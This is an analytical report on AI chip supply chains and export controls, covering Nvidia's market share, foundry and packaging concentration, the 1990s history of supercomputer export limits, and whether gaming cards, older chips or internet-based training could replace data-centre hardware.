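Many published figures for Nvidia's share are higher. Huxiu gives it about 90% of the accelerator market, Akimitsu 86% and Peddie 95%. Price explains much of the gap. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300 at about $43,000 and Google's TPU v6e at about $4,100, so the Nvidia chip is roughly four times as expensive for the same rated computing power. This comparison makes Google's chip look a little cheaper than it is, because $4,100 is what Google pays its supplier, not what an outside customer would pay. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provided 61% of the computing power sold in the third quarter of 2025 but accounted for 77% of spending. Some analysts may also leave out chips that companies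 design for their own use. If only Nvidia and AMD are counted, Nvidia's share of spending that quarter was 95%.

Computing power is the better measure for export controls and treaties, because a customer refused Nvidia's chips wants to know how much computing power other designers can supply, whatever the price.

### Custom chips and Broadcom

The main competition to Nvidia comes from its own largest customers. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) cites a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. It also puts that year's growth in shipments at 44.6% for custom chips and 16.1% for GPUs sold on the open market. If both rates continued, custom chips would overtake GPUs in about 2031. Huxiu reports that AMD's quarterly data-centre revenue also more than doubled in a year, to $6.7 billion. Some customers were trying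 Nvidia's rivals before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*.

Custom AI chips often involve another shared supplier. Google draws up the general architecture of its TPUs, but Broadcom turns it into a physical design and places the orders with TSMC, as Epoch AI explains, so Google in effect buys its TPUs from Broadcom. Broadcom also works with Meta, and with OpenAI on a chip called Jalapeno. Three designers that look independent in market-share tables therefore depend on one American firm for the same stage of the work. Broadcom is easier to replace than TSMC, since Marvell offers similar services and a large company could hire its own engineers. Even so, Washington could stop or delay several custom chips at once by restricting Broadcom.

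Google and Amazon used to offer their chips almost entirely through their own cloud services, so they could cut off a customer by closing an account. Both have now begun selling chips to others. Each sale gives the buyer another option besides Nvidia, but the seller can no longer disconnect that buyer.

### More designers, the same factories

A finished AI chip needs a design, a processor from a foundry, memory and packaging. Output cannot exceed whichever of these is scarcest:

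finished chips = min(orders, processors, memory, packaging)

Suppose designers order 100 chips, and suppliers can provide processors for 90, memory for 80 and packaging for 60. The industry will finish 60 chips. A new designer ordering another 50 would change who gets those 60 chips but not increase the total. If one company does all the packaging, it can also deny chips to every designer, however many there are.

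Akimitsu measured concentration at these steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), on which 10,000 means a single seller. His figures use 2025 market data.

| Step | Largest supplier's share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
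| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu gives no index for AI accelerators, only the largest firm's share of about 86%, which alone contributes 7,396 to the index. If four companies split that share equally, at 21.5% each, they would together contribute about 1,850, close to the level at which American regulators call a market highly concentrated. If TSMC made and packaged all four companies' chips, the index for packaging would still be 8,100, and ASML would still be the only seller of EUV machines. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC already makes the chips of all five large technology companies that design their own.

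More designers could still weaken the chokepoint over several years, because a foundry that wants to compete with TSMC needs large customers. The OECD says Samsung, the second-largest foundry, built up advanced capacity partly by seeking orders for custom chips. If Nvidia were the only designer, Samsung's only potential customer would be a company with long-standing ties to TSMC. With ten designers competing for scarce capacity at TSMC, some would accept the trouble of adapting a design to Samsung's process.

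### Limits of the concentration figures

The quality of Akimitsu's data varies from step to step. ASML's 10,000 is the most reliable figure because no other company sells EUV machines. The packaging and memory shares are estimates by market-research firms, and he warns that such shares change from quarter to quarter. The 86% for accelerators is the least reliable figure. He attributes it in the text to a supply-chain report published in 2021, but in the note under his table he attributes it to unnamed analysts and presents it as a 2025 figure, which a 2021 report could not have measured.

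The index also depends on whether one counts computing power or spending. For accelerators sold in the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's estimates give an index of about 4,300 by computing power, which makes chip design about as concentrated as memory. The index by spending is about 6,100, which is much of the way from memory's level to packaging's.

Akimitsu acknowledges that a powerful customer can limit how a dominant supplier uses its position. Nvidia buys most of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, so TSMC would lose heavily by refusing it but almost nothing by refusing a start-up. The index for packaging is 8,100 in both cases, so it does not capture this difference.

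The index also does not show when one company owns several steps. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report that TSMC is considering making an advanced type of memory at Nvidia's request. If this memory competed with HBM and TSMC took a tenth of the market from the three existing makers in proportion to their size, the memory index would fall from 4,174 to about 3,480. That would look like progress, but designers would then depend on TSMC for a third component. An American or Taiwanese government might find it easier to deny chips to someone, even though every published index had stayed level or fallen.

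### New factories and packaging plants

TSMC plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona on ten chip factories and two advanced packaging plants. Hart attributes the plan as much to geopolitical risk as to demand from American customers. The plan would change where chips are made more than who makes them. According to Akimitsu, Taiwan produces 92% of the world's leading-edge chips. If a quarter of that production moved to Arizona, Taiwan would have 69% and the United States at least 23%. The concentration index by country would fall from about 8,460 to about 5,290, while TSMC's share would stay the same.

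Chip production in Arizona would probably make American export controls easier to enforce, because Washington can regulate a factory there directly. It would also give the United States some supply if a war or blockade cuts off Taiwan. The effect on an international treaty is less clear, because inspectors would have more sites to visit but would still deal with one company.

Samsung and Intel could reduce dependence on TSMC. The OECD reports that Intel, after years of technical trouble, has started large-scale production of its most advanced chips in the United States following a $32 billion investment. If Samsung and Intel each took 15% of leading-edge manufacturing and TSMC kept 70%, the index would be 5,350, and a designer that TSMC refused would have two other places to go. A refusal would then work only if South Korea and the United States also took part. But all three foundries buy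 their EUV machines from ASML, so the Dutch government would have as much influence as before. ASML depends on a subsidiary of the German company Carl Zeiss for optical parts and owns 24.9% of that subsidiary.

The OECD finds that TSMC, Samsung and Intel all want to outsource less of their chip packaging. This would concentrate work that looks easier to spread among suppliers than chipmaking, since specialist firms such as ASE and Amkor already package less advanced chips. A designer that switches foundry may then have to switch packager as well, which makes the change harder and the existing supplier more secure.

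### A financial shock

A collapse in AI spending could affect the shared suppliers as well as the designers. Signs of trouble appeared in the autumn of 2026. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that the PHLX index of chip companies' shares had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

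If share prices fall, TSMC's existing plants will keep running as long as customers order chips. Those orders are at risk if lenders demand higher interest or stop lending, and the cloud companies then buy less. Orders could drop suddenly because so few companies do most of the buying. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If they account for a similar share of new orders, halving their purchases would cut total demand by more than a third.

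A fall in AI chip sales would hurt designers more than their suppliers. Data-centre products have provided over 80% of Nvidia's revenue since 2024, so halving those sales would cost it at least 40% of its revenue. AI chips account for only about a third of TSMC's revenue (Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*), so the same fall in orders would cost TSMC about a sixth of its revenue, provided that its other customers kept buying. Start-ups that sell only AI chips and need new investment every year or two would be in the worst position.

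ASML faces a different risk. Foundries buy most of their new machines when they expand, so ASML could lose many of its orders if chip production merely stopped growing. Even after a terrible year, though, it could still be the only seller of EUV machines. A slump would end that chokepoint only if it lasted long enough to destroy ASML or one of its key suppliers, and governments would have strong reasons to prevent that.

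The circular financing that worries the Bank of England includes chip suppliers. In mid-November, Parekh cited a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC was setting up a $500 million fund for chip start-ups and its own suppliers. TSMC's board had also approved investments of up to $500 million each in Anthropic and OpenAI, which use chips that TSMC makes. If AI companies failed, TSMC would lose some of this money and some of its orders at the same time. The sums are small for TSMC, less than 1% of its Arizona plan, but they could keep a few chip designers in business through a downturn and give them another reason to stay with TSMC.

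On balance, a slump would probably make the chokepoint last longer. Intel and Samsung need customers to pay for new foundry capacity, and fewer would be available. TSMC could offer spare capacity at lower prices, making switching less attractive. Some of the 150 or so companies with new chip designs would close, including any that, like Groq, avoided the concentrated suppliers.

If a heavily indebted cloud company went bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell the AI chips already in its data centres quickly, perhaps in many small lots. Thousands of chips could reach buyers who had never dealt with Nvidia or Google, at a time when the designers and regulators who might have tracked them had less money to do so.

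## Supercomputer export controls and the spread of ordinary processors

During the 1990s, computing power spread to buyers whom American regulators could not track. At the start of the decade, the regulators licensed exports of a few very fast computers, nearly all American or Japanese. By 2004, an ordinary desktop computer scored at least 30 times higher on the government's performance scale than the slowest machine classed as a supercomputer in 1992.

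### Control by two producing countries

The United States and its allies founded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to keep Western technology out of the Soviet bloc. Its members agreed on a list of restricted goods and could block one another's sales. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes computer controls before the 1990s as fairly simple, because the world had only a few supercomputers and American firms had made almost all of them. The controls seem to have worked. In *Building on the Basics*, a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) found few Cold War cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained a fast Western computer and put it to use.

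In the early 1980s Japanese companies began to compete with American supercomputer makers. Buyers refused by the United States could now turn to Japan, so in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries, including non-communist ones that CoCom did not cover. For seven years they used a list of the ten or so fastest computers.

In 1991 they replaced the list with a numerical limit of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which American regulations adopted the next year. Officials calculate a computer's MTOPS rating from its hardware specifications, adjusting for the length of the numbers it handles, without running a program. Two machines with the same rating can therefore perform very differently on real work.

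Supercomputer sales could come with strict conditions, such as requiring the seller to monitor the machine around the clock, audit its usage records or restrict physical access to it. India installed a Cray X-MP at its weather bureau in 1986 on terms that barred other scientists from using it, and Indian institutes began building their own computers.

In January 1985, the Commerce Department had already let companies export small computers such as the IBM PC-XT freely, because manufacturers around the world were selling millions of PCs through countless dealers. From then on, the government had to keep deciding where to draw the line between mass-market machines and supercomputers.

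CoCom dissolved in 1994, when its members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is voluntary. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, so one member may sell what another has refused.

### From vector machines to clusters

Classic supercomputers were vector machines, such as those made by the American company Cray. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, which suits simulations of weather or air flow. Manufacturers custom-designed these processors, built few of them and charged tens of millions of dollars for a complete machine.

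By 1995 a workstation with one mass-market processor could match a single-processor Cray Y-MP from the late 1980s. This happened for the same reason that the Lisp machine had died out. Goodman and colleagues put the cost of developing and manufacturing a competitive processor at billions of dollars, which only the PC and workstation markets could repay. Supercomputer makers started buying processors from other companies, and Cray built its T3D from DEC's Alpha chip.

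Workstation makers also began putting several processors with shared memory into one cabinet. Silicon Graphics did so in 1988, Sun followed in 1992, and by 1995 the largest such servers held 64 processors. An owner could make a server faster by switching it off, inserting more processor boards and restarting it. In 1994 a Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the maximum eighteen. A foreign buyer could import a small version that needed no licence and add boards later, perhaps without the maker knowing.

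A cluster needs even less from the maker. It consists of separate workstations or PCs joined by an ordinary network, with software that divides the work among them. In the mid-1990s anyone could download suitable software for free. Regulators could not single out any part of a cluster, because every component was a common product with many innocent uses.

Slow communication between machines limited early clusters. Their networks were 10 to 100 times worse than a supercomputer's internal links in capacity and delay. Suppose each step of a calculation takes one workstation 100 seconds, and splitting it across a network adds 5 seconds of data exchange. Ten workstations then need 100/10 + 5 = 15 seconds, which is 6.7 times as fast as one. A hundred need 100/100 + 5 = 6 seconds, which is only 17 times as fast. With links a hundred times better, a hundred processors would need 1.05 seconds and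 be 95 times as fast.

Tasks that split into independent pieces, such as drawing separate parts of an image, avoid most of this penalty, but weather models do not, because each region's weather depends on its neighbours'. Test results from the period showed reasonable gains on most tasks with up to 8 or 12 workstations but seldom much beyond that. Goodman and colleagues therefore decided that shared-memory servers, rather than clusters, should determine how fast a computer had to be before it needed a licence.

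### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

In 1993, the Clinton administration wanted to raise the limit from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan objected, and in February 1994 the limit became 1,500.

In January 1996 the United States set different computer export limits for four groups of countries, called tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy without a licence, while Iran, North Korea and five other countries could buy almost nothing. Most of Latin America and South-East Asia needed a licence only above 10,000 MTOPS. In Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, military buyers needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers above 7,000.

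The table gives the general supercomputer limit for 1992 and 1994, and from 1996 on, the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3. The separate military limit ended in 2000.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
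| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 |

Between January 1996 and January 2002 the limit rose from 7,000 to 190,000, a factor of about 27. That is 4.8 doublings in 72 months, or one every 15 months on average. But the limit stayed at 7,000 for the first three and a half years, and the whole increase came in the last two and a half.

McLoughlin and Fergusson put the performance of new desktop computers in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. All of them exceeded the 1996 limit for military buyers in China, and the faster ones also exceeded the civilian limit. A typical PC in 1998, with a 350-megahertz Pentium II, rated about 408 MTOPS. The civilian limit in 1998 therefore equaled the combined rating of about 17 PCs, and the 190,000 limit equaled that of 16 to 32 PCs from 2004. The government had roughly kept the limits in step with desktop computers, but a buyer who could make 20 or 30 of them work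 together no longer needed a computer that required a US export license.

A server design probably prompted the last increase in the export limit, to 190,000 MTOPS. Press reports linked the increase to Intel's new Itanium processor, which was rated at 6,500 MTOPS by itself. A popular server design with 32 Itaniums was rated at exactly 190,000.

### Three premises and six factors

Goodman and colleagues wanted officials to derive the limit from evidence, where earlier revisions had usually followed pressure from industry. They argued that a control on fast computers makes sense only if three premises hold:

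1. Some problems of great importance to national security need fast computers, and slower ones solve them badly or not at all.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on such problems.
3. Fast computers have features that allow governments to control them effectively.

Export controls on supercomputers serve no purpose if important work can run on slow machines or if no country of concern could do that work even with fast ones, and they have no effect if buyers can get the machines despite the controls.

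From these premises they derived a range for the limit. The lower end is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot control or that countries of concern already have. The upper end is the least computing power that any important military task above that level requires. A limit below the range would be ineffective, while one above it would allow exports of computers that can perform at least one of those tasks.

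For mid-1995, they put the lower end of the range for a workable limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found that one group of weapons research tasks needed about 7,000 MTOPS, and that a group of military operations, such as defending ships against missiles, needed about 10,000. This left room for a limit between 5,000 and 7,000. But they expected the lower end to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. If they were right, the controls would stop protecting both groups of tasks within five years, and would then be useful only if new tasks appeared that needed still faster machines. Some famous tasks already fell far below the range. The designers of the F-22 fighter, for example, had used a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS.

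The lower end depends on which computers are uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues treated this as a matter of degree and named six factors.

| Factor | Effect on control |
|---|---|
| Size | Small machines are easy to move and need no special building |
| Age | Owners resell machines after a few years, and the maker loses track of them |
| Scalability | Owners can add processors after the export |
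| Units in the field | Companies said tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand machines |
| Dealers | A maker that sells through dealers may not know the final buyer |
| Entry price | Below about $500,000, many universities and company departments can afford one |

They judged that a server became uncontrollable about two years after its release, once many were in use and a second-hand market had formed. Their main examples were the Silicon Graphics Challenge series and Cray's CS6400. Both makers were confident that they knew where nearly all of these machines were, but not that they knew how many processors each now contained.

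### GAO's rebuttal

The administration relied heavily on this study when it set the 1996 limits. In *Export Controls* (1998), GAO, Congress's auditor, argued that the evidence did not support the decision. Goodman and colleagues had called machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable without measuring how many had leaked to countries of concern or what it would cost to track them. They put the limit on how many machines could be tracked at between 200 and several thousand, a range GAO considered too vague to apply. GAO also asked government agencies for cases in which a country of concern had illegally upgraded an exported computer, and they supplied none.

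At a Senate hearing that September, Jeffrey Phillips of GAO testified that Goodman and his co-authors had admitted that machines in the 4,000 to 5,000 range did not meet the study's definition of uncontrollable (U.S. Senate, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999).

GAO also looked for foreign companies that could supply China or Russia. Three Japanese firms competed worldwide. Two reported no sales to Tier 3 countries, and the third reported sales only by region. A German company had sold several machines above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries, and a British company had never sold outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had export controls similar to those of the United States. China, India and Russia built few computers of their own, generally rated at about 2,500 MTOPS or less. GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries had no readily available foreign source of unrestricted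 computers above 2,000 MTOPS.

The Commerce Department replied that GAO was looking at the problem in a Cold War way. GAO asked whether anyone other than the United States would sell China a fast computer, while Commerce asked whether China could get one anywhere, including an American machine from a dealer in a third country. Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the hearing, suggested that if American companies dominated foreign sales, such computers could be widely available abroad only because Washington allowed it.

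Nobody had properly examined the premise about foreign military ability. The government had asked Goodman and colleagues to assess what countries of concern could do with fast computers, but they lacked the data, and officials changed the limits anyway. An Energy Department study of nuclear uses, finished in June 1998, found that China had the most to gain, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests, because its scientists could combine simulations with data from earlier explosions. A new nuclear state would need only PCs to design a simple bomb.

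### Which side later events support

GAO had the stronger argument about the machines of 1996 to 1998. American companies exported 3,967 computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more between January 1996 and September 1997, and only 77 went to China. Licensing fewer than four direct sales to China a month would have added little work for a department that had approved 395 licences in fiscal year 1995. Resale was harder to control, because the other machines went to 67 countries and some companies had recorded dealers as the final users. But these were expensive servers, at least five times as fast as a typical PC on the MTOPS scale, and the government had not shown that tracking them was too costly.

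The longer-term forecast by Goodman and colleagues proved right. In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) judged hardware controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, later found in a review that widely available systems had "more than exceeded our 1995 control levels". By December 2000, GAO itself was calling the control system ineffective and MTOPS outdated.

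The speed of ordinary hardware is better evidence than the rising limits, which are weak evidence for either side because officials based them partly on the 1995 study. In 2002 a single Itanium chip was almost as fast as the 1996 civilian limit, and within two years desktop computers had reached that speed.

GAO's proposed remedy would have solved only part of the problem. Goodman and his co-authors had suggested in 1998 that officials rate each computer at the highest speed to which its owner could upgrade it. GAO cited this suggestion as a sign that such machines could become controllable again. The change would have stopped buyers from importing a small server and filling it with processors, but they could still have built a cluster from PCs that needed no licence even when fully upgraded.

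The export control became less effective even though American companies still dominated the market. In 1995 they or their licensees made nearly all the microprocessors in these machines, but they sold so many, through so many dealers, that Washington could no longer keep the chips from a determined buyer. In January 2003 the government largely stopped requiring licenses for exports of general-purpose microprocessors, although exports to military users in China and Russia still required them.

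### Enforcement

The 1996 change sharply reduced what the government could see. Approved export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, while recorded exports of fast computers rose from 301 to 3,330. Exporters had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was military, which was especially difficult in China, where many state companies had close ties to the army.

Some machines soon reached buyers the controls were meant to exclude. The US government had refused several requests to export computers for Russian nuclear work, but Russia obtained 16 IBM machines (17 by GAO's count) and installed them at Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. The US government asked for the computers back, but after two years of talks Russia moved them to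 a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

In another case, a Hong Kong distributor for Sun sold a computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha in 1997. That machine did return to the United States. The House Select Committee on China, chaired by Christopher Cox, later judged that China had been using fast computers in nuclear weapons work. It also found that Chinese users were clustering slower machines to gain speed.

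Congress responded to such sales with a law that took effect in 1998. Exporters had to tell the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and officials had ten days to object. The department also had to inspect each of these computers in person after delivery.

Inspectors making these checks could confirm that a computer was at the right address, but its owner could easily hide what it was doing. To find out, an expert would have had to examine the machine's internal records, and embassy staff without that training made most of the visits. Before the law, embassy staff had made only 20 visits in three years, and special teams had made another 19 in 1997.

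China allowed no inspections until it signed an agreement in June 1998. By January 2002 the backlog of inspections had reached about 700, and a Commerce official testified that China had refused access to advanced computers with possible military uses. Congress had tied inspections to a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS. A 1999 law let that threshold rise with the one for advance notices, but the backlog still included older machines that were no longer fast enough to need control.

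Advance notices ended in March 2001, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. Exporters still needed a licence, even for a machine below the limit, if they knew that the buyer would use it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles. That rule did not depend on speed, so faster processors could not make it obsolete, but it worked only if the exporter knew how the buyer would use the machine.

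### A new measure in 2005

By 2001 many experts wanted to drop MTOPS, and some wanted to end the controls altogether. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argued that no single number could describe the performance of networked computers. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, preferred controls on software. Others proposed restricting the switches and cables that join computers into clusters, but these were cheap and available from other countries. President Clinton supported ending the computer controls as he left office, but the law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law.

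In December 2005 the Wassenaar countries replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. The new measure counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind that scientific simulations use most. Officials take each processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second (teraflops) and multiply it by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind. They then add the results for all the processors to get a total in weighted teraflops.

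The weights favour ordinary hardware. A vector machine with a peak of 2.5 teraflops counts as 2.25, while a machine with the same peak built from ordinary processors counts as 0.75. An exporter could therefore sell three times as much raw speed in ordinary processors before reaching a given limit. The weighting roughly allowed for the difficulty of making many processors work together, and it let regulators concentrate on specialised machines, which few companies made.

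The controls continued in this reduced form. In 2009, Bureau of Industry and Security guidance still required exporters to report licensed shipments to Tier 3 countries above 0.75 weighted teraflops. For machines built from ordinary processors, that threshold equaled a peak speed of 2.5 teraflops, less than 3% of the 92 teraflops that an IBM supercomputer had reached in January 2005.

In October 2022 the United States imposed much broader controls on computing exports to China. They cover advanced chips as well as supercomputing capacity, and the Bureau of Industry and Security justified them partly by the use of such hardware in artificial intelligence (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Because the controls cover chips, a buyer cannot avoid them by importing the most advanced processors separately and assembling the computer domestically.

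## Whether consumer and older hardware can replace data-centre chips

Controls on supercomputers weakened in the 1990s because ordinary processors caught up with custom ones. The nearest equivalents today are gaming cards, which shops sell to anyone, and older AI chips their owners no longer need for the largest projects. Gaming cards have so far fallen further behind data-centre chips, especially for training. But the best models that run on a single card have stayed within about a year of the best models anywhere, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power.

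### Three chips compared

The table compares three Nvidia products: Rubin, a data-centre chip now in full production; the RTX 5090, Nvidia's flagship gaming card of 2025; and the A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its own memory.

| Measure | Rubin | RTX 5090 | A100 | Rubin ÷ RTX 5090 | Rubin ÷ A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 4,000 | 210 | 312 | 19 | 13 |
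| Memory (GB) | 288 | 32 | 80 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 19,200 | 1,792 | 2,039 | 11 | 9 |
| Link to other chips (GB per second) | 3,000 | 128 | 600 | 23 | 5 |

The figures come from Nvidia's specifications for Rubin, the RTX 5090 and the A100, except the RTX 5090's link speed. Nvidia lists the link only as PCI Express Gen 5, the standard connection inside a PC, which runs at about 128 GB per second.

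The gap between data-centre chips and gaming cards has grown since 2020. That year, the A100 was 4.4 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as the top gaming card, the RTX 3090. Rubin is 19 times as fast as the RTX 5090, though this is partly because Rubin is newer. Gaming cards have also gained little memory, going from 24 to 32 GB while data-centre chips went from 80 to 288 GB.

In the 1990s, mass-market sales paid for the development of the best processors. Nvidia now earns most of its revenue from data-centre products, so those chips can repay the largest development budgets.

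Gaming cards look much better per dollar. Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500 in August 2025, so nineteen of them would match Rubin's 16-bit arithmetic for less than $48,000. That is not much more than the price of Nvidia's B300, the generation before Rubin, at roughly $43,000. The nineteen cards would also hold twice as much memory as one Rubin chip. But they would draw about 11 kilowatts, while Nvidia's plans for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips allow only 2.5 kilowatts of total site power per chip. They would also have much slower links.

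Gaming cards avoid only some of the chokepoints. TSMC also makes the RTX 5090's processor, but the card uses GDDR7, a more ordinary kind of memory, instead of HBM.

### Running a model and training one

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Memory size therefore decides whether a model fits on a chip, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it can answer a single user:

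tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model in memory

A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 16 GB. An RTX 5090 can read the whole model from memory 112 times a second, an A100 127 times and a Rubin chip 1,200 times. Generating text for one user takes about one such read per token, so the RTX 5090 could produce up to about 112 tokens a second, which is far faster than anyone reads.

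Larger models have to be split across several cards. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it needs 2 Rubin chips, 7 A100s or 16 RTX 5090s. The slow links between gaming cards matter little here, because the cards pass on only a few thousand numbers for each token.

A company with millions of users can use each reading of the parameters to answer many requests at once, so arithmetic speed and links matter more to it than to someone running a model for themselves. A gaming card that serves its owner well can be an expensive way to run a large service. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The estimate for agents accounts for memory and links as well as arithmetic.

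Training a model takes much more memory than running it. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so an RTX 5090 can run a model of about 60 billion parameters but train one of only 2 billion. Developers train larger models by dividing the work among many chips, which must repeatedly exchange the parameter updates they calculate.

When training a model with 10 billion parameters, chips might exchange 20 GB of data at a time. Sending that much data takes about 0.013 seconds between two Rubin chips, 0.3 seconds between two RTX 5090 cards in the same machine, and 44 minutes over a home internet connection with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. A large training run makes hundreds of thousands of such exchanges. The gap in link speed therefore matters most for training, whereas the gap in memory matters most for running a model.

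### Older data-centre chips

Older data-centre chips suit training better than gaming cards do. The A100 has nearly five times the RTX 5090's link speed to other chips and two and a half times its memory. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) trained on it is 3.9 years.

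After that, most chips seem to stay in use. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) said that data centres buy older chips second-hand to run models and do scientific computing. Nvidia has an interest in this claim, because buyers will pay more for new chips they expect to resell. But Fortune (2025) also reported that analysts found strong demand for older chips and said better software had brought the A100 to two to three times its original speed. gentic.news reports that Amazon's cloud business has never retired an A100 server and has rented them all out. If so, few of these chips have yet reached second-hand buyers.

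Older chips provide a small share of the world's AI computing power. All the AI chips in existence at the end of 2023 were equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s. If capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year from the 15.7 million H100 equivalents of late 2025, those chips will provide less than 3% of the total by the end of 2026. Together they still have nearly five times the computing power of one of the largest data centres of late 2025, which held the equivalent of 300,000 H100s. To match that one site, a second-hand buyer would have to buy about a fifth of these older chips from many owners who are still using them.

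### Training over the internet

Some developers have tried to train AI models without data centres by pooling computers over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, with standard methods, training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years over home connections.

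Researchers have found ways to send much less data. With a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before exchanging results, which cuts traffic by up to 500-fold. Participants can also round the numbers they send from 32 bits to 8 or 4, or send only the largest changes. However, with eight participants, DiLoCo needs 1.5 times as much computing power as a single participant would for the same result. If every further eightfold increase in participants multiplies the requirement by 1.5 again, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much.

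DiLoCo also requires each participant to hold the whole model. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained this way, would need about 160 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. That is five times the memory of an RTX 5090, so DiLoCo removes the need for a data centre's fast links but still requires its chips. Pluralis, another developer, instead splits the model across machines so that gaming cards can be used. It has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on volunteers' machines.

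Models trained over the internet are small by frontier standards. By December 2025, the largest trained from scratch had 8 to 40 billion parameters, and each took 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that this is about 1,000 times less compute than was used for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. A 72-billion-parameter model was still being trained. The largest active network, Templar, had about 1/300 of the effective speed of a frontier data centre.

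The gap may be narrowing. Since 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued through 2026, the gap would shrink from 1,000-fold to about 250-fold that year. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up after about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

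Pluralis argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that no basic technical obstacle prevents frontier-scale training over the internet, even though internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre. Pluralis has a business to promote, but Epoch AI also thinks such training is technically feasible. Epoch AI doubts whether decentralized networks can gather enough computers.

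Epoch AI uses two earlier networks as a guide to how far internet networks could grow. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment. Its machines cannot train AI models, but the same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre, enough for a frontier training run in 2025. Epoch AI concludes that internet networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The upper end depends on the network paying its participants, since volunteers have never contributed close to $30 billion of equipment.

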